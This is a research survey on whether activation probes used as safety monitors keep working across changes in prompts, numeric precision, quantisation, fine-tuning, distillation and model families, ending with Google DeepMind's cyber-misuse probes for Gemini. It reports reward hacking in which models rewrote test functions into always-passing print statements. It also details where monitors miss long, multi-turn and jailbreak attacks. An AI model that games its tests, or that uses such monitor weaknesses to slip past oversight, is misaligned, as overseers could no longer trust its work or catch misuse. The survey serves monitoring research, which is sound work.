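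With bare statements, transfer depended heavily on difficulty. At layer 25 of the larger Llama model, the F0 probe worked well on F1, F2 and F3 but much worse on F4 and F5. F3 is easier than it looks because a claim that both cities are in France can be checked one city at a time, without counting. Probes trained and tested on the same task had an AUROC of about 1.0 with two cities and about 0.8 with three, and longer lists lowered it only slightly further. In arithmetic, the A1 probe was less accurate on A2 and even less accurate on A3, and the A2 probe scored below 0.65 on A3. All four models had the same trouble with the harder factual tasks. Harder statements were also longer, so length may explain part of the decline.

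The researchers then changed only the prompt. They trained probes on bare statements and tested them on the same tasks with "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. The AUROC dropped sharply in some layers for F0 and F1, and the drop was consistently large for F3 to F5. It dropped less for arithmetic probes, with the largest drop for A1 at layer 12, where the probe scored only about 0.65 even on bare statements.

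For the simple factual tasks, these drops confirm that transfer between prompts with and without the instruction failed in some layers. The directions for the two kinds of prompt were nearly perpendicular, but this had left open whether transfer would fail. Probes trained under differently worded instructions had very similar directions, whether the prompt asked for "true or false" or asked if the model could evaluate the statement.

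In a separate test, using the same instruction in training and testing helped arithmetic probes transfer to the factual tasks F0 to F2. Without instructions, the A1 probe already averaged 0.96 on these tasks, but the A2 probe transferred weakly. With general instructions to judge correctness, A1 averaged 1.0 and A2 averaged 0.96. A3 probes improved similarly, except with the instruction "Is the following correct?", where the A3 probe scored only 0.59 on its own task. An instruction worded specifically for arithmetic helped less.

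In one control experiment, the researchers kept the question "Is the following correct?" but left out "Answer:", and the probe directions stayed close to those for bare statements. In another, they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with a request to read the sentence or with the nonsense phrase "Green table running bright". The directions then moved, though less than with a real instruction, and transfer between tasks was similar to that for bare statements. So neither the question nor the answer cue seems to be enough on its own to produce the effect of a real instruction.

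One explanation is that the two together prepare the model to give a verdict, and the probe detects the verdict the model is about to give. A probe trained on arithmetic would then work on facts because both tasks end in the same kind of answer. Poulis and colleagues did not compare their probes with the models' outputs, so this is untested. If it's correct, the higher transfer scores would be little evidence that the probes can detect lies, because a lying model's verdict differs from the truth.

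The benefit also differed in the Gemma models, where instructions mainly improved transfer from the counting tasks (F3–F5) to F0–F2. All four models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and none is a reasoning model.

A probe's score can change under a new prompt without being wrong. Poulis and colleagues cite work by Schouten and others (2025) in which placing a premise before a statement changed the probe's score for that statement. If the premise makes the statement more likely, a good truth probe's score should change. Cleaner tests add words that don't affect whether the statement is true, such as the instructions above or the pirate-style answers in Kumar's deception experiments.

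### Decoding rules and reasoning levels

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes to predict, before a model had written anything, whether it would solve a problem. The probes used activations from the last few tokens of the prompt, and the labels came from the model's answers. One experiment compared greedy decoding with a majority vote over five answers. Another compared the low, medium and high reasoning levels of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

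They trained new probes for every decoding rule and every reasoning level, so the probes' scores show whether success is decodable in each setting, but not whether a probe from one setting works in another. Testing transfer between decoding rules would take little compute. The activations at the end of the prompt are the same as long as the prompt is, so a researcher could score the existing outputs of the probe trained on greedy answers against the majority-vote labels. A test across reasoning levels would need new activations, because GPT-OSS-20B takes its reasoning level from the system prompt.

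The average AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.78 at low reasoning to 0.64 at high reasoning, while the model solved more problems. The average covers three mathematics benchmarks of very different sizes and excludes a fourth, from the AMC school competitions.

| Benchmark | Test questions | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
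| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| Average of these three | | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

About four fifths of the fall in the average comes from AIME 2025. At high reasoning, the model got 28 of the 30 questions right, so the AUROC of 0.375 depends on how the probe ranked only two wrong answers against 28 right ones. That makes 56 pairs, of which the probe ordered 21 correctly. Another table in the paper gives 0.286 for a probe trained and tested on the same data, a difference of five pairs. On MATH, by far the largest test set, the score hardly changed.

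The same two questions also undermine Lugoloobi and colleagues' suggestion that extended reasoning makes the information less linear. They based it on a small neural-network probe that averaged 0.76 at high reasoning. But this probe did worse than the linear one on MATH (0.823 against 0.855) and GSM8K (0.610 against 0.680), so its whole advantage came from AIME 2025, where it scored 0.858.

The decline on AMC is better evidence because it is based on nearly 3,000 questions. But the score of a classifier that used only the words of the question also fell, from 0.692 to 0.625, which is about two thirds of the probe's drop of 0.102. The model's success rate on AMC rose from 60% to 84%, and the remaining failures may have been harder to predict from the question. The rest of the probe's drop could reflect a change in the activations.

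The comparison between decoding rules has a similar weakness. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average AUROC was 0.84 with greedy decoding and 0.76 with majority voting. On MATH, the scores were 0.837 and 0.838. Most of the difference came from AIME 2025, where the model solved two questions with greedy decoding and five with majority voting.

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested transfer between benchmarks separately at each reasoning level. Probes trained on MATH scored 0.710, 0.725 and 0.692 on GSM8K at low, medium and high reasoning. Probes trained on GSM8K scored 0.662, 0.540 and 0.656 on MATH. Neither set of scores falls steadily as reasoning increases, so these results don't suggest that longer reasoning makes success probes transfer less well between benchmarks.

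*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* tested whether probes transfer into and out of a thinking mode, which was one of the four ways of prompting in its crossed matrix. These probes identified a secret word that the model had learned through fine-tuning, not truth or correctness.

### Batch size and number formats

Even with identical text and weights, a model's activations can vary slightly with how the computer does the arithmetic. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors often change the order of additions when the batch size (the number of inputs they handle at once) changes. An operator may also switch from a 32-bit number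 format to a 16-bit one, which rounds more coarsely.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how batch size and number format affect probes. It tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, in one 32-bit format (fp32) and two 16-bit formats (fp16 and bf16). bf16 can hold larger numbers than fp16 but rounds about eight times more coarsely. Khatri trained 768 probes for film-review sentiment or spam, each at batch size 4 in a single format, and tested them without refitting in the other configurations. The probes used activations either at the end of the prompt or at the 5th, 10th or 20th generated token.

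At the end of the prompt, the changes had little effect. Accuracy moved by at most 0.47 percentage points across 1,392 transfers. Khatri also ran the same probe on both versions of each example, and its prediction flipped in only 0.076% of cases.

The generated text was much less stable. When two tokens have almost equal probabilities, a rounding error can change which one greedy decoding picks, and the rest of the text may then differ. The following percentages compare pairs of runs of the same model on the same inputs.

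| What differs between the runs | Verdicts that flip at the prompt | Different token at position 20 | Verdicts that flip at position 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in fp32 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Batch size, in fp16 | 0.02% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Batch size, in bf16 | 0.14% | 25.1% | 3.6% |
| Format, fp32 against bf16 | 0.12% | 31.7% | 4.4% |

At position 20, verdicts flipped in 12.9% of cases where the generated text had diverged and in 0.15% of cases where it appeared to match. The diverged cases were about a fifth of the total but accounted for about 96% of the flips. Numerical changes therefore affect these probes mainly by changing the generated text. An operator could avoid this by using software whose results don't depend on batch size.

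Most of these flips didn't show up in accuracy. At position 20, 2.76% of verdicts changed, but 6,671 moved one way and 6,813 the other, so accuracy changed by an average of 0.31 percentage points. The average change in AUROC was at most 0.0005. So a stable aggregate score doesn't guarantee that a monitor will flag the same conversations after a configuration change.

One configuration failed because Gemma-3-4B produces some activations larger than fp16 can represent. Most of the stored values were not valid numbers, so no probe could use them. This failure is easy to detect, unlike one in which a probe's predictions reverse without producing an error.

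Sentiment and spam are easy tasks, and accuracy on spam was 91% to 99%. Deception probes often have smaller margins between the classes, so a small disturbance may change more of their classifications. Production systems also use batches larger than 16, and those batches vary more. For the two 8B models, the fp32 runs used a different type of graphics processor, so comparisons between fp32 and the 16-bit formats reflect a change in hardware as well as in precision. Comparisons that change only the batch size don't have this problem.

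### Quantised weights and chat templates

Quantisation compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, often four instead of sixteen. Because this changes the weights, it can disturb activations more than a new batch size does. A direct test of transfer would be to train a probe on the 16-bit model and score it on the 4-bit version without refitting. Published tests of this kind are hard to find, and the closest studies are on related questions.

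In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) compared truth probes on 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the probes on five topics and tested them on a sixth, under one prompt that asked for honesty and three that asked for lies. In the upper layers, accuracy was close to 1.0 for both versions under all four prompts. This is good evidence that truth remains linearly decodable across topics after 4-bit compression. But the probes appear to have been fitted separately for each version and prompt, so the probes' directions could have changed without affecting the scores.

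The result may also not hold under stronger compression. With 4-bit weights, the model's own accuracy at judging negated statements stayed above 91%, but in one 2-bit version it fell from 93% to 49%. Fu and colleagues report probe accuracy only for the 16-bit and 4-bit versions.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) tested probes that detect false answers in 4-bit models, and reported peak AUROCs of 0.998 on the HaluEval-QA benchmark and 1.000 on a synthetic one. The study trained and tested its probes on the compressed models, with no full-precision baseline, so it shows that an operator can build a good probe after quantisation. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) measured an activation-based score for harmful content in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.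 The score fell from 5.67 to 5.42 at 4 bits, and this 4.4% change was the largest for any concept tested. This suggests that the classes stay about as far apart as before, but a probe's threshold could still need adjusting.

A chat template is the fixed set of markers that separates system instructions, the user's message and the model's reply. The success probes from Lugoloobi and colleagues use activations at the markers that follow the question, and the best marker position varied between models and benchmarks. Another template may have a different token at that position or none, so a researcher would have to choose a new position before testing the old weights. Khatri used a single software setup and raw text with no template, so those tests don't show whether the near-perfect stability at the end of the prompt would hold under a different template or serving software.

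## Tests that change the model's own training

Fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning can change a model far more than quantisation does, and developers may apply any of them after someone has trained a probe. Each produces a new checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights at one point in its training. An operator must then decide whether to keep the old probe or collect new labelled examples and train another.

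### How an old probe can fail when the information remains

Training can shift, rescale or rotate activations without making two classes harder to tell apart. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. Lies average (1, 0) and honest answers average (−1, 0), with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. The probe **w** = (1, 0) with b = 0 then has an AUROC of 0.92, and an operator flags every score above 1. The table shows what happens to this probe after five possible changes.

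| Effect of further training | Old probe's AUROC | Lies caught | False positive rate | Refitted probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 50% | 2% | 0.92 |
| Every activation shifts by (1.5, 0) | 0.92 | 93% | 31% | 0.92 |
| Every number halves | 0.92 | 16% | 0.1% | 0.92 |
| Activations rotate by 60° | 0.76 | 31% | 7% | 0.92 |
| Activations rotate by 90° | 0.50 | 16% | 16% | 0.92 |
| The class averages move half as far apart | 0.76 | 31% | 7% | 0.76 |

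Shifting or halving these activations leaves the scores in the same order, so the operator only needs a new threshold. But the order can change if training rescales some activation values more than others.

Rotation does more damage. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) derives how much class separation a probe loses when the activations form two equal, round clouds. If the direction between the class averages turns by an angle θ away from the probe's direction, the separation is multiplied by cos θ. A 30° rotation leaves 87% of the separation, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to about 0.90. A 60° rotation leaves half and a 90° rotation leaves none. Beyond 90°, the probe ranks the two classes in reverse.

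In the last row of the table, half of the separation is actually lost. The old probe gives the same results as it does after a 60° rotation, so no test with it can distinguish the two cases. A new probe trained on the new checkpoint can, because it reaches an AUROC of 0.92 after the rotation but only 0.76 after the loss.

Refitting can mislead. The new probe might succeed by using a shortcut that exists only in the new checkpoint, and a linear probe might fail because the model now encodes the information nonlinearly. If the labels come from the model's own answers, further training can also change which examples are positive, which can make the labels easier or harder to predict.

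*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes a case in which a fixed reader fails but a refitted one works. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. The researchers trained one oracle on activations from the original Qwen3-8B and another on activations from a copy that was hiding the word "leaf". They passed each oracle's own activations at layer 33 through its output head, the part of the model that scores every possible next token. This fine-tuning had left the output head unchanged.

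On hints from the cooperative "leaf" models, the median rank of "leaf" among 151,936 tokens was 3 in the first oracle and 8,788 in the second. Linear probes fitted separately to each oracle's layer-33 activations identified the hidden word 94.3% of the time in the first and 93.0% in the second. The second oracle's activations still contained the information that distinguished the words, but its output head no longer turned it into the right word.

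### The hidden-word matrices

The same paper's crossed experiment, described earlier, tested probes on checkpoints they were not trained on. It combined two fine-tuning protocols, two data mixtures and four kinds of prompt. "Cooperative" models learned only to hint at their secret word, while "strict" models also learned to refuse direct requests for it. For the prompts, the researchers asked for a hint, tried to extract the word, supplied a neutral reply such as "I understand", or asked the model to think about its word silently. They kept Qwen3-8B's step-by-step reasoning mode off throughout.

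There were five secret words, so chance accuracy is 20%. Each of the 16 conditions used five of the 20 fine-tuned checkpoints, one for each word. The researchers computed a separate matrix for each of layers 4, 8, 18 and 33. They present the matrices as heat maps and describe transfer off the diagonal as strong, but give no averages by type of change. Those averages would matter because the 240 off-diagonal cells include different kinds of test.

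| What differs between training and testing | Cells per layer | Same checkpoints in both? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 48 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning only | 48 | No |
| Fine-tuning and prompting | 144 | No |

Probes could score well in the 48 prompting-only cells by identifying the checkpoints rather than the word. So could a separate group of probes, which the researchers trained on activations pooled from all 20 checkpoints and the original model. Chance accuracy for these pooled probes is 16.7%.

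Another measurement in the paper suggests that the pooled probes may have recognised the checkpoints. The researchers subtracted the original model's average activation from a fine-tuned model's average on the same kind of prompt, then passed the difference through the output head. If fine-tuning had added the secret word in a form that the output head can decode, the word should rank near the top. The table compares these ranks at layer 18 with the pooled probes' accuracy. Each rank is the median over the five words, for models trained only on secret-word data. A random word would rank at about 75,000 to 79,000.

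| Prompt | Pooled probe's accuracy | Rank of the word, cooperative models | Rank of the word, strict models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a hint | 99.7% | 6 | 20 |
| Tries to extract the word | 99.9% | 22 | 76,200 |
| Followed by a supplied neutral reply | 100.0% | 2,486 | 5,483 |
| Asks for silent thought | 99.9% | 10 | 2,401 |
| Asks an unrelated question | 99.2% | 734 | 50,700 |

When someone tried to extract the word from a strict model, the word ranked no better than chance, yet the probes almost always identified it. The probes could have detected the word in a form that the output head can't decode at that layer. They could equally have detected which checkpoint they were applied to, which would also explain how they identified the word while the model was answering arithmetic questions.

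In the 192 cells that change the fine-tuning, each probe runs on checkpoints it wasn't trained on, so recognising checkpoints can't explain high scores. But these cells don't completely isolate the word. The strict models' training data consists of the cooperative data plus refusals and some control examples, so the "leaf" models in all four combinations were trained on related conversations. A probe could detect some other feature the models learned from those conversations. Ruling this out would require models trained on independently written conversations about the same word.

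### From a base model to its successors

In the hidden-word experiment, the property itself came from fine-tuning. Tsatsos tested the more common situation, in which someone trains a probe on an existing model and the developer then releases a successor. He trained probes to detect harmful requests, using four base models (Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B), and applied them unchanged to two successors of each model. One was the developer's instruction-tuned chat model, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

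Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Both classes contain alarming words, and one of the safe prompts is "How can I kill a Python process?" For tests on XSTest, he held out each type of safe prompt together with the unsafe prompts that use the same kind of wording. He also tested the probes on OR-Bench, which none of them had trained on. It has 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones.

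| Base model and test set | Base probe on base model | Base probe on distilled model | Refitted on distilled model | Base probe on chat model | Refitted on chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, XSTest | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, XSTest | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, XSTest | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |
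| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OR-Bench | 0.747 | 0.737 | 0.746 | 0.763 | 0.735 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OR-Bench | 0.669 | 0.711 | 0.713 | 0.693 | 0.752 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, OR-Bench | 0.702 | 0.713 | 0.724 | 0.755 | 0.815 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, OR-Bench | 0.840 | 0.825 | 0.847 | 0.851 | 0.871 |

When a probe trained on a base model was applied to a successor, its AUROC rose in most cases and never fell by more than 0.015. Probes refitted on the successor could still do better. On OR-Bench, for example, the Qwen2.5-14B probe gained 0.053 on the chat model, but a probe trained on the chat model's own activations scored another 0.060 higher. The classes had become easier to separate in the successors' activations, and the old probe captured only part of that improvement.

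Changing the prompts hurt probe performance far more than changing the checkpoint did. On the base models alone, the probes' AUROC was 0.09 to 0.24 lower on OR-Bench than on XSTest. OR-Bench may be harder, and without a probe trained on it we can't tell how much of the drop comes from poor transfer. A classifier that saw only short runs of characters in the prompt had an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest and 0.640 on OR-Bench, so the base probes' advantage over this classifier shrank to as little as 0.03 on OR-Bench.

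Although the AUROCs were stable, the probes flagged more harmless prompts after distillation. At the default threshold, an estimated probability of harm of one half, the base probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts on their own models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. Since the probes ranked prompts about as well as before, a likely explanation is that distillation raised the scores of both classes, as in the shifted row of the invented example.

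These results came even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 30° to 35° under distillation and by 17° to 34° under instruction tuning. As in the earlier transfer matrices, the angle alone predicted the change in AUROC poorly.

Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation rotated most of them about as much as the harmfulness direction, so the rotation was not specific to harmfulness. The base probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation available in the distilled models, more than the 82% to 86% that the cosine rule predicts. Some of the rotation may therefore have been in directions that the probes ignore. But this pattern is based on only four models, and the chat models didn't show it consistently.

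An earlier run also included checkpoints trained from the base models by reinforcement learning alone. The AUROC changed by at most 0.002, but the activations had hardly changed either. The average cosine between the old and new activations for the same prompt was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. Tsatsos left these checkpoints out of his main results because they were too similar to the base models to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

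The result covers one distillation recipe and base models from two families. The tests also ran the chat models on plain prompts without their usual chat template, so they did not cover the change in inference setup that a deployed chat model would add by using the template.

### Transfer between different models

Models derived from the same original model start with the same activation coordinates, but models trained separately from scratch do not. Even if their activation vectors have the same number of entries, the 500th entry in one has no particular relation to the 500th in the other. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, transferred ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth, and the probes performed at chance.

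Their solution is to describe each activation by its relation to a shared set of examples, called anchors. They run both models on the same 300 or 600 anchor prompts and store the activations. For a new input with activation **h**, the coordinate for an anchor with activation **a** is the angle between the two:

arccos(**h** · **a** / (‖**h**‖ ‖**a**‖)).

With 300 anchors, every input becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the length of the model's activations. A probe trained on these angles in one model can then run on another without further labels, after one pass over the anchors in the second model. The main version joins the activations from all layers into one long vector before computing the angles, so there is no need to match layers.

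Rotating all the activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the angles between them, so anchors remove these two of the changes in the invented example. They don't remove a shift, because adding the same vector to every activation changes the angles.

Bakker and Louizos tested three kinds of label: which answer to a multiple-choice question is correct, whether the model's reply is unsafe, and whether its solution to a mathematics problem will be correct, judged after 128 tokens. The transferred scores in the table are averages over target models. For each target, they chose the source probe that worked best on the other source models, using no labels from the target.

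| Label and dataset | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchor probe, same model | Anchor probe, different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Correct solution, MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

On multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, changing the model did not reduce the probe's performance. On MATH, a probe transferred from another model did as well as an ordinary probe trained on the target model. But the transferred probe may be detecting a property of the problem, such as its difficulty, since the same problems are hard for most models. Scoring the probe only on problems that one model solves and the other doesn't would test this.

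TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, gave the weakest transfer. Most of the loss came from Llama-3.2-3B, the least accurate model on the dataset. Every probe transferred to it from another model performed near chance, although its own probe was strong. A plausible cause is that the transferred probes had learned to detect the option the model was about to choose, which is a good guide to the right answer only in a model that usually chooses correctly. In the same experiments, anchor probes for the chosen option transferred almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.983.

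Probes can also fail to transfer to a capable model. On MATH, probes trained on the other models scored only 0.524 to 0.531 on GPT-OSS-20B, while probes trained on that model reached 0.785 to 0.787. This is consistent with a representation that has moved or been reorganised but still holds information a refitted probe can use. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and Bakker and Louizos suggest that this may contribute to the failure. The failure was specific to the task, since probes for multiple-choice answers transferred to the same model without difficulty.

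Most of these tests changed the model but kept the dataset. When Bakker and Louizos also switched the dataset from MATH to the easier school problems in GSM8K, the transferred anchor probes had an AUROC of 0.705, compared with 0.630 for an ordinary probe that stayed on its own model. This gain did not hold in every test. A probe for unsafe replies scored 0.651 after moving to a new model and from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat.

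Anchors can also help probes keep working across successive versions of one model. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on XSTest for two Qwen2.5 models and then fine-tuned the models on examples of refusals. The all-layer anchor probes held up better than ordinary probes after this fine-tuning and after quantisation.

### Reward hacking across checkpoints and environments

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring to get a high score without doing the task as intended. It often arises through training, so a probe for it has to work on checkpoints that don't exist when someone builds the probe.

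Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, simulated this with adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model through fine-tuning. They trained a control adapter on ordinary instructions and a hack adapter on examples of reward hacking. Their monitor uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation with a small number of active features. It applies logistic regression to these features to distinguish the two adapters, and averages the probabilities over tokens and layers. They tested it on new adapters whose training data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward hacking.

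For each adapter, they compared the monitor's decisions with GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers. The scores are F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct (precision) and the share of hacks that the monitor catches (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Reward hacking in the training data | Falcon3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (used to train the monitor) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
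| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% (used to train the monitor) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The monitor did about as well on the unseen mixtures as on the hack adapter it had trained on, except for Llama at low percentages. This is evidence that it transfers to new checkpoints, but every mixture drew on the same two sources of data, so the result doesn't show whether it transfers to a new environment.

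The classifier may also have learned a shortcut, because Wilhelm and colleagues labelled each activation by the adapter that produced it, not by whether the particular answer was a hack. A classifier that recognised traces of the hacking dataset would give higher scores as the share of that data grew, and the average score did rise. The comparison with GPT-4o is a more direct test, but F1 depends on how common hacks are. If GPT-4o judged 80% of an adapter's answers to be hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.89.

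Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied hacking that emerged during reinforcement learning. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on programming problems and let the models edit the function that tests their code. The models learned to replace the tests with print statements that always pass.

To find a "shortcut" direction, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences about subjects other than programming. The sentences in each pair differed only in whether they described an easy but illegitimate solution. The direction is the average difference between the two sentences' activations across 60 of the pairs. Wu and Tang extracted it separately from the original model, a checkpoint trained without access to the tests, and a checkpoint trained with access. Each checkpoint's direction had a cosine of at least 0.99 with the original model's.

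This comparison used the same sentences on new checkpoints, so it shows that the models still represented those sentences in nearly the same way. It doesn't show that a probe would score the models' code correctly. The reinforcement-learning checkpoints that Tsatsos set aside had also barely changed, so stability after this kind of training is weak evidence of stability after training that changes a model more.

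Wu and Tang also tested the direction on code. It separated hacking from non-hacking attempts with an AUROC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 0.51 and 0.57. This is a real transfer to a new environment, because the data changed from short general sentences to programs written during training. But the test covers only one new environment, and the hacks there are easy to recognise because the code visibly rewrites the test function. A direction could score well by responding to that code, without detecting anything that would carry over to a different kind of cheating.

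Wu and Tang then lowered the reward for attempts with high shortcut scores. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that good results before training don't guarantee that a probe will keep working once its score becomes part of the training signal.

Bergen and colleagues (2026), whose study Tsatsos summarises, changed the environment and kept the model fixed. They trained probes on synthetic examples of reward hacking, again using the difference between class averages, and found that the probes transferred to evaluation environments that had supplied no training data. A developer who wants to monitor a new checkpoint on new tasks needs probes that transfer to both at once, which neither this study nor the adapter experiment tested.

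## Evidence from probes in production

In live traffic, inputs vary in length, topic and number of turns all at once, and one rule has to handle them all. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests how probes perform under these conditions at Google DeepMind. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash on a user's input and flag requests for help with cyberattacks.

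Cyber misuse is hard to detect because network defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. A second language model can check every conversation, but this may double the running cost. A probe costs far less because it uses activations that Gemini has already computed.

### Nine test sets

The training data contained 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless requests and only 41 multi-turn attacks. The nine test sets covered many more kinds of input. Four were harmless: ordinary coding requests, security questions that resemble attacks, multi-turn security conversations that never become malicious, and very long coding prompts. The other five contained short attacks, long attacks, conversations that gradually become malicious, and two kinds of jailbreak (attacks worded to get past safeguards).

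Kramár and colleagues built long harmless prompts, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, by adding whole code repositories to real coding requests. They built the long attacks similarly, placing the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. A probe therefore couldn't separate the two sets by length. They discarded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because the underlying request matched one in the short training data.

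### Why long inputs defeat a probe

A probe scores each token and then has to combine the scores into one for the prompt. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 10, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. A prompt with 100 harmful tokens and 100 others averages 4.5. If a 900,000-token prompt contains the same 100 harmful tokens, the average is about −0.999, and the probe misses the request.

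Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. Suppose one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold by chance. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens then has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, but for 900,000 tokens the chance is 1 − e^(−0.9), or 59%. The true increase would be different because real tokens aren't independent, as this calculation assumes, but every extra token can still trigger a false alarm.

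Attention probes are a compromise that learns which tokens matter and takes a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1. Many small weights can still add up to more than a few large ones. If each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, 100 harmful tokens have 99.9% of the total weight in the 200-token prompt but only 10% in the 900,000-token prompt.

A linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 99% of the long attacks. One probe that used maximum scores missed none of them, but it flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks and flagged no harmless long prompts. It raised too few alarms on long inputs, whereas Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes raise too many.

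### Designs that combine averages and maxima

Kramár and colleagues tested three new designs. All of them first pass each activation through a small neural network.

- **MultiMax** has several scoring directions, called heads. It takes the highest token score for each head and adds them up.
- **The rolling attention probe** computes an attention-weighted average over every window of 10 consecutive tokens, then takes the highest window. The rest of the prompt can't dilute a harmful passage, and a single odd token usually has less influence than it would in a pure maximum.
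- **The AlphaEvolve probe** came from an automated search, in which a language model repeatedly modified the code of an attention probe and kept the versions that scored well. The resulting design uses both the highest and the lowest values across the prompt.

The table compares two of these with older designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was prompted to classify the same inputs. The "moving average" probe is a linear probe that averages recent tokens, giving older ones less weight, and uses the highest average. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

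| Test set | Linear, mean | Linear, moving average | Attention | Rolling attention | AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless inputs flagged* | | | | | | |
| Short coding requests | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Short security questions | 11.4 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Long coding prompts | 0.5 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Multi-turn security conversations | 8.2 | 75.4 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 6.6 | 19.7 |
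| *Attacks missed* | | | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7 | 11.4 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 9.7 | 8.6 |
| Long attacks | 99.1 | 1.7 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.3 | 5.4 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 32.1 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 11.3 | 8.7 |
| Automated red-teaming | 47.6 | 14.2 | 43.4 | 42.5 | 27.6 | 20.7 |

The rolling attention probe was trained only on short data but missed just 3% of the long attacks. An ordinary attention probe trained on long data missed 1.3%, but its training cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The AlphaEvolve result is a less strict test of transfer to long inputs because its search used some long prompts to select designs.

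Multi-turn attacks remained difficult to detect. The rolling attention probe missed 26% of them, about three times its miss rate on short attacks. The moving-average probe missed only 5% but flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations, so it seems to have been reacting to the subject of security. Both sets of conversations were synthetic, and the harmless set was small. The error rates reported for the harmless set are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that one conversation changes the rate by 1.6 percentage points.

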